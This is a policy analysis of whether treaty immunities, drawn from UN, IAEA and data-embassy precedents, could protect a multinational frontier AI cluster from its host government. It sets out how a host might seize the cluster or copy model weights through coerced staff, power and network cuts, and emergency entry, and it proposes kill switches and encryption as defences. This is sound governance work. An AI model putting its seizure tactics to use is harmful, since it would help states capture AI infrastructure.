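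UN Yemen (2026) reported that on 29 January 2026 the Houthis entered at least six UN offices in Sanaa and took most of the telecommunications equipment and several vehicles to an unknown location. No staff were working in the offices at the time. The UN had not agreed to the removal and received no explanation. For more than a month the Houthis had also refused to let the UN's humanitarian flights land in Sanaa.

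Arab News' *UN says Yemen's Houthis seized telecoms equipment, vehicles* links the raids to a campaign against alleged Israeli spy rings since the start of the war in Gaza. A movement that fears spies would naturally target the radios and satellite links, and an army at war could also use them. The Houthis may value the detainees as bargaining chips. There is no report that they have returned the equipment.

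So far, those who have suffered the consequences are mostly Yemenis who need aid. On 1 December the Security Council condemned al-Shami's death and demanded the release of all the detainees, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council condemns death of staffer in Houthi detention* (2026), but it announced no new penalty. The UN's human rights arguments about the detainees are useful in Sanaa because they do not depend on who governs Yemen, but they do not protect an empty office.

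### Regimes that left organizations alone

Tinoco's government hosted an international organization, the Central American Court of Justice, which five republics had created by treaty in 1907. The court sat in San José, Costa Rica's capital, and delivered its best-known judgment, in a case between El Salvador and Nicaragua, on 9 March 1917, about six weeks after the coup. It closed a year later because its founding treaty expired.

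Tinoco had good reasons not to interfere with the court. Another treaty of 1907 bound the same republics not to recognize a government that came to power in a coup until free elections had restored constitutional order. He needed their recognition, and raiding their court would have made it harder to get. All of them except Nicaragua recognized his government. Costa Rica had also won a case against Nicaragua at the court in 1916, and the court held nothing worth seizing.

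A regime can respect an organization's buildings and still kill one of its staff. Chile's military government gave ESO land for its telescopes, but in 1976 its secret police murdered Carmelo Soria, a UN official in Santiago. He worked for a body attached to ECLA, the commission whose immunities Chile had also granted to ESO.

Luis Almagro, then head of the OAS, told its council after the Managua raid that "the worst American dictators, including the Somozas, never took measures like these," according to Q Costa Rica. The Somozas ruled Nicaragua for more than four decades, after the first of them took power by force. Almagro was hardly neutral, and he didn't explain why the dictators had held back. For most of that time they had American support and few quarrels with the OAS, so they had little reason to interfere with its office.

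### Recognition, money and survival

One view of these cases is that even a ruler who despises the law wants recognition and loans from other governments, and will leave an international organization alone to get them. Tinoco fits this view very well. Germany fits it at first, since it sought respect through the police commission's meetings before it took the organization over. The many military regimes in the Americas that never raided an OAS office are also consistent with it.

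But this incentive lasts only as long as the reward is available. In April 1918 the United States announced that it would never change its attitude to Tinoco, which removed most of his reason to please Washington. Nicaragua was in a similar position with the OAS, which had already rejected Ortega's election, so the regime could expect no more recognition from it and could still borrow from another organization. Other governments therefore weaken an organization's protection if they cut a regime off completely, although refusing to recognize a violent usurper may be right for other reasons.

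The rival view is that rulers fighting for survival care very little about such consequences. The Houthis are the best evidence. They hold staff of an organization that feeds people under their rule, and they have begun capital trials during a war that has escalated sharply in recent months. But they had already detained 73 people by June 2026, so the latest escalation cannot explain most of the arrests. Earlier Israeli strikes and fear of spies explain them better.

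The regimes behind the other two takeovers were not fighting for survival. Germany was at the height of its power when Heydrich claimed the presidency of the police commission in 1940. Ortega had jailed his main rivals and faced no armed threat in 2022. Both regimes acted because they expected almost no consequences, and they faced almost none. Whether a host expects punishment therefore seems to matter more than whether it feels secure.

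Three takeovers and a few cases of restraint cannot settle the argument. Raids make news, but nobody lists the offices that coup leaders ignored, so the known cases exaggerate the danger. Restraint is also hard to interpret, because a regime that wants nothing from an office will leave it alone with or without a treaty. Most importantly, the regimes gained little of material value: a rented house, some radios and vehicles, and a few thousand police files. The cases show that a regime will break its promises for a small gain when it risks little, but they provide no direct evidence of what it would risk for equipment worth billions.

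## Could the same status protect a jointly owned AI cluster?

Several groups have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. Their plans would put computing hardware worth billions of dollars in one country, or a few, while other countries paid part of the cost.

### Proposals for shared AI projects

Many of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can, and CERN is a common model for them. Elliot Jones's chapter on a "CERN for AI", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites, discusses what an international AI research organization might work on. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single facility for the most advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. Under that plan, a host state that seized the facility would control the only lawful project of its kind.

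Other plans start from the cost of a cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool public and private money for a shared one. It estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as training a model on it.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models (the most capable ones) and would need to do so to protect its members' sovereignty. It puts the European Union's existing and planned AI computing sites at more than €20 billion and warns that latecomers will find it harder to catch up. The hosts of such a project would probably be middle-sized democracies like those that host CERN and the IAEA.

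In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research group Forethought doubts that CERN is the right comparison, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. It prefers Intelsat, which governments founded to own a global communications satellite system.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a draft treaty, though it warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and host half of the computing power, and the other founders would host the rest. One or more private companies would develop the AI under contract.

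The note proposes safeguards in case the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". Leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

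But the draft treaty has no clause on inviolability, requisition or staff immunity. It also treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any response if it took over the cluster.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI with shareholders in many countries, which would avoid creating a new treaty organization. The wide shareholding might discourage a government from taking over a company, but it would still be subject to the host state's ordinary law on expropriation.

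### Data embassies

The nearest existing arrangement is the data embassy, a data center in one country that holds another government's data under a promise of legal protection. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first. Estonia wanted its government to keep working if an attack disabled its computers at home. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the 1961 treaty on embassies covers servers, so it asked for a separate treaty.

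Under the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), the rooms holding Estonia's data are inviolable and exempt from search and requisition. Estonia's equipment there is immune from every form of legal process. All the data count as Estonian archives, which are inviolable, and Luxembourg may not restrict the site's communications. In an agreement about an AI cluster, the same wording would classify the model weights as archives, so nobody would need to argue about whether the term covers them.

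The dispute clause is better than the IAEA's because a host cannot stop the tribunal from forming by doing nothing. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and after three months either can ask the ICJ's President to make any missing appointments. Another useful clause applies after the agreement ends. If it is unclear who represents Estonia, perhaps because an invader has set up a rival government, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives and hand them only to a legal representative.

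The agreement also has gaps. Luxembourg may presume consent to entry in a fire or "other emergencies" without trying to ask first. Either country can leave on 24 months' notice. The agreement gives people no immunity and has no clause on electricity, only a promise to provide the rooms "in full working condition".

Nobody has tested the agreement under pressure, and Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's government records. An AI cluster would tempt a host much more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats access to foreign computing power as the most demanding kind of digital embassy, partly because a host's promises do not bind chip suppliers, cloud companies or the governments that control exports.

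Saudi Arabia wants to attract larger projects, and in April 2025 it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a "private hub" in the country under its own law. Bird & Bird's *KSA* compares the protection of these hubs to diplomatic immunity, with an exception letting Saudi officials enter for threats such as a fire or a national emergency.

Saudi Arabia could easily end the protection. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Council of Ministers could terminate any hub agreement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations. The law's provisions would then apply for another 120 days. That is long enough to copy a database to another country, but not to build a new data center for a large AI cluster. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*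 notes that the country has not enacted the draft law.

Bahrain already has a law that lets foreign customers keep data in approved cloud centers under their own law, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Such laws are quicker to adopt than treaties, but a host that has only a statute can repeal it without breaking a promise to another state.

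### Who can grant the status

Only states can grant inviolability, because it limits what their own police and courts may do. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who explains that ordinary backups in a foreign cloud remain subject to the host's courts and warrants. A company that built an AI cluster could get permits, tax relief and a contract from the host, but not the status of an international organization.

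A cluster with several owners would normally need two treaties: one to create an organization that owns the machines, and a headquarters agreement between that organization and the host. Copying Estonia's agreement for each owner would work less well because it protects only equipment that Estonia owns. The owners would have to divide the racks among themselves, and leased chips would have no protection.

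#### The American immunities act

Forethought's plan would put half of the project in the United States, where the main law on the subject is the *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945). An organization qualifies if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the President designates it by executive order. The President may later limit or withdraw any of its immunities, or revoke the designation "at any time", for abuse of the immunities "or for any other reason". Intelsat received this status in 1973 and ITER in 2007.

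Even with the designation, the protection is weaker than under a headquarters agreement. The U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (2016) makes an organization's property immune from search and confiscation and its archives inviolable, but has no similar rule for its premises. The Secretary of State can also end a staff member's protection by notifying the organization that the person is no longer welcome and allowing them a reasonable time to leave.

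The US International Organizations Immunities Act gives organizations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court held, in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, that this means the immunity foreign governments have today, which generally doesn't cover their commercial activity. People could therefore probably sue an organization over computing time it sold in the United States.

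American policy toward international organizations can also change quickly. On 7 January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving 66 of them (Karsu, *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*). Nine days later President Donald Trump designated the Board of Peace, a body that grew out of his plan for Gaza, under the immunities act (Federal Register, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization*, 2026).

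States that want to put a cluster in the United States should therefore insist on a treaty with its own ban on entry. The President could not cancel that ban by revoking a designation. Congress could still override it with a clear statute, as the judge explained in the PLO office case, and a president might withdraw from the treaty. Either step would take longer than signing an executive order and would be harder to do unnoticed.

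### How a host could take over the cluster

Suppose seven states own a cluster through an international organization, and one of them hosts it under an agreement that copies the IAEA's agreement with Austria. If the host's president dissolves parliament, rules by decree and wants the cluster for the security services, the agreement still binds the host.

The organization's main legal remedy is arbitration, but the host can block it by not naming an arbitrator. Even if the host names one, arbitration could take more than six months to begin.

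#### Orders to staff

Security officers could order an administrator who is a citizen of the host state to hand over passwords. The rules that would protect an Austrian administrator at the IAEA would apply to her too, but the judge who decides on her immunity may owe his job to the president.

Getting the passwords could take one evening, while arbitration would take many months. The only quick remedy is for her to report the visit so that her colleagues can cancel her access within minutes.

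A contractor's employees are more exposed because they are not the organization's officials. If the developer were a company from the host state, the president could give orders to its managers without going near the cluster. Forethought's plan would create this risk in the United States if the project hired an American company.

#### Cutting the power

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at the largest operating AI site, Colossus 2, drew about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If it ran continuously at that power, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. That is more than six times what CERN used in 2024, and more than Luxembourg uses in a year.

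Cutting off power to a similar site would breach Section 12 of the IAEA agreement, but no host is likely to promise such a large customer the same priority as its own essential agencies. In a cold winter, even a well-meaning government would probably want to switch off an AI cluster before rationing power to homes, and that would give a hostile government an easy excuse to cut the cluster off.

Batteries would normally last only minutes. Diesel generators producing four kilowatt-hours per liter would burn about 5.7 million liters a day, roughly 190 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters each, and the host would control the roads. The host could also cut off the water. The World Economic Forum estimates that the largest AI sites need up to 19 million liters a day, about as much as a town of 50,000 people. The cluster would stop long before any tribunal met, though it could restart once power and water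 returned.

#### Cutting the network

Section 12 also covers telephone lines and other public services, but the Estonian agreement more clearly forbids any restriction on communications, so its wording is the better model for a drafter. The remedy is again arbitration, which could take a year or more, while the other owners would lose access to the cluster as soon as the host cut the connection. Satellite links, which the host could jam, might carry control signals but probably not the traffic of millions of users.

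A host that cut the network cables could also stop the other owners from using a kill switch that works by sending a shutdown signal. A safer system would require regular permission from abroad and shut the machines down when it stopped arriving.

#### Blocking parts and visas

Chips, cables and cooling pumps fail regularly in a cluster this large. The host could hold replacement parts at customs and take months to process visas for foreign engineers. If the organization already owned the parts, holding them would breach the ban on interference with its property. Section 27 of the IAEA agreement protects staff on their way to the seat.

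A breach would be hard to prove, because customs offices and consulates are often slow for ordinary reasons. By the time the organization had enough evidence for arbitrators, a large part of the cluster might be out of use and most of the remaining engineers might be citizens of the host state. A fixed deadline for visas and customs clearance would make any longer delay a breach in itself.

#### Entry in an "emergency"

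The president might send in firefighters with computer specialists after a fire alarm. Data centers do catch fire, and a recent fire at a South Korean government site destroyed a significant amount of data, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

Under the IAEA text, this would be a breach unless the host could show a real necessity. Under the Estonian text, the host could presume consent. The Saudi exception for a national emergency would protect the cluster even less, because a president who had just dissolved parliament would very likely have declared an emergency.

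A short visit could be enough to copy a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. At one gigabyte per second, copying it takes about 17 minutes. If the weights were encrypted and the keys were abroad, the specialists could not use the copy. Arbitrators could later order the host to destroy its copies, but nobody could check that it had destroyed them all.

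#### Armed seizure

The host's soldiers could occupy the site in an afternoon. That would breach the bans on entry and requisition and the host's duty to keep the organization from losing its seat, but no legal remedy works that quickly. If the founding treaty let members sue one another at the ICJ, one of them could ask for emergency measures, but when Mexico did so after the raid on its embassy in Quito, the court took about six weeks to answer and refused the request. A final judgment or award could take years, and the host might ignore it.

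The other owners could act sooner by shutting the machines down, stopping their payments and refusing to supply new chips. Individual governments could also freeze the host's money, as the United States froze Iran's in 1979.

### Losing the cluster and the host gaining it

The owners could lose the use of the cluster without the host being able to use it. How much the owners lose and the host gains depends on what the host does.

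| Host's move | How soon the other owners lose the cluster | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to staff | Perhaps never | Passwords, and possibly the weights |
| Power cut | Within minutes, or days with generators | Bargaining power only |
| Network cut | At once for remote users | Control on site, if its people can log in |
| Blocked parts and visas | Gradually, over months | Fewer foreigners on site |
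| Emergency entry | Perhaps never | A chance to copy files |
| Armed seizure | At once | The chips, and any weights it can read |

The owners have no reliable protection against losing the cluster, because the host controls the territory around it, but they can make it harder for the host to use. Chips that worked only with regular permission from abroad would be of little use to the host's security services, at least until their engineers found a way around the lock. Model weights that nobody could decrypt without several governments would be even harder to exploit.

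These measures might not stop a host that captured a working cluster from extracting the model's weights, because a model has to be in a readable form inside the chips while it runs. The World Economic Forum recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even from whoever operates the machine. That protection may not hold against a government that has the hardware and months to work on it. A kill switch also lets any government that holds one stop everyone else's work.

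A host that seized the cluster would gain less from it over time. More than 90 percent of advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to the World Economic Forum, and only one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the other owners included the Netherlands and had Taiwan's cooperation, the host could lose its supply of new chips and spare parts. But the host could still do a great deal with a large cluster in the year or two before the machines wore out or fell behind.

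Splitting the cluster equally among three host countries would limit what any one government could seize to a third of the machines. The owners would have to pay for extra buildings and network links, and training would be slower if a single run had to use distant sites.

### What inviolability would add

Inviolability might delay a takeover. A president who wanted a private company's data center could order its managers to obey a national law, and most would. Taking an international organization's cluster would require officials to break a treaty openly, and some might object or ask for written orders. Even a one-day delay could give engineers time to shut down the cluster and delete the keys to the weights. But police in Quito and Managua did not hesitate to enter inviolable premises, and a president who had just dissolved parliament would probably choose loyal officers.

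The ban on entry also makes violations easier for the other owners to recognize. Governments can argue for months about whether a safety order or a delayed visa was reasonable, but they can't easily argue about whether soldiers are in the building. A treaty could make the soldiers' presence the trigger for sanctions, so that the owners would not first have to agree on what had happened.

The main weakness of inviolability is that the host can stop the cluster without entering the premises, and can get the weights through a member of staff. Inviolability is also most likely to fail when the stakes are highest. A government that believed the cluster would decide a war, or keep it in power, might accept any penalty the other owners could impose. The status could then do harm if the owners had relied on it and put all their machines in one country or spent less on encryption.

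Inviolability should probably support the technical protections rather than replace them. The owners need the law to define when they may lock the machines and to give them the right to do so without the host's permission. Without that right, the host could call a remote shutdown sabotage and prosecute the engineers who helped.

### Regulators and courts

The same rules could also keep out officials with good reasons to enter. If the organization trained a model that helped criminals disable a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to sue the organization, and a regulator would need the organization's consent to examine the cluster. If the agreement copied Section 8 of the IAEA's, the organization could adopt its own safety rules and suspend a conflicting national law on its premises until arbitrators ruled.

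This is a more serious problem for an AI developer than for a physics laboratory, because an AI developer's product can harm people far from the site. The problem would be worse if the project had the monopoly Forethought recommends, since no competitor or outside regulator could check its work. A private company might also support such a project partly to escape national law. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project.

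A jointly owned cluster's premises could be inviolable without being exempt from the host's laws, inspections or lawsuits. The host's AI safety law could apply on the site by default, as French nuclear law does at ITER, and inspectors could have agreed rights of access, as they do at CERN. The organization could accept lawsuits over injuries and commercial contracts and pay claims from insurance, so that nobody would need to seize its chips.

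But every power that helps a good regulator would also help a bad government. The president in the scenario would want the same powers over an AI cluster that France has over ITER.

One solution is to give the power to suspend operations to a safety body with inspectors from several member states. The host alone could order a short suspension, such as three days, but only the safety body could extend it. Inspectors could read records and test models on site but not remove the weights. This would let the host halt the cluster quickly if it feared an accident, but would give it very little help in seizing the machines.

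### Clauses to change

A drafter could start from the IAEA agreement, because Austria cannot withdraw from it on its own and has no general right to put its security first. The drafter should keep the agreement's rule that precautions must not prejudice the agency's "independent and proper working" and add that security never justifies requisition or control of the computers.

The entry clause should cover fires and other physical dangers to life, and exclude cyberattacks and political emergencies. Rescuers should have to call a duty officer, with a second one abroad in case the first does not answer. They should leave when the organization asks them to, as under Britain's agreement with the European Forest Institute. Nobody who enters in an emergency should be allowed to connect to a computer or remove a storage device.

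The definition of archives should include model weights, training data, software and encryption keys, wherever they are and whoever holds them. The definition of property should include leased chips and machines that belong to a contractor or a member state. The host should promise not to order a contractor or its employees to do anything it could not order the organization to do.

If the host promised the cluster electricity ahead of homes and hospitals, it would probably break that promise in the first shortage. It could instead promise never to cut the cluster's supply by a larger percentage than it cuts supply to other big industrial users. Arbitrators could check this against the grid operator's records. The host should also guarantee enough power and notice to shut the cluster down safely.

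The members should choose the arbitrators when they sign, so that a tribunal already exists when a dispute begins. One arbitrator should be able to issue a binding order within days, even if the host does not appear. The treaty should also let any member sue the host at the ICJ.

Sanctions should begin without a vote. If officers enter without consent or detain an administrator, the host should lose its votes and the other members' payments, and the organization should be allowed to lock the machines and move the keys. An outside body, such as the arbitrators, could check the facts within a few days and reverse the measures if the alarm was false. Under Forethought's draft, a host with more than a third of the votes could block the response.

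The last part of the treaty should cover the organization's departure from the host country. Estonia's rule that data be returned only to a legitimate representative would help if two people claimed to be the organization's director. A host that ended the agreement early should have to let the organization remove its machines and pay it for the buildings, as Chile would have to pay ESO for its telescopes. The notice period should be long enough to build a replacement site, which would take years for a cluster the size of Colossus 2.
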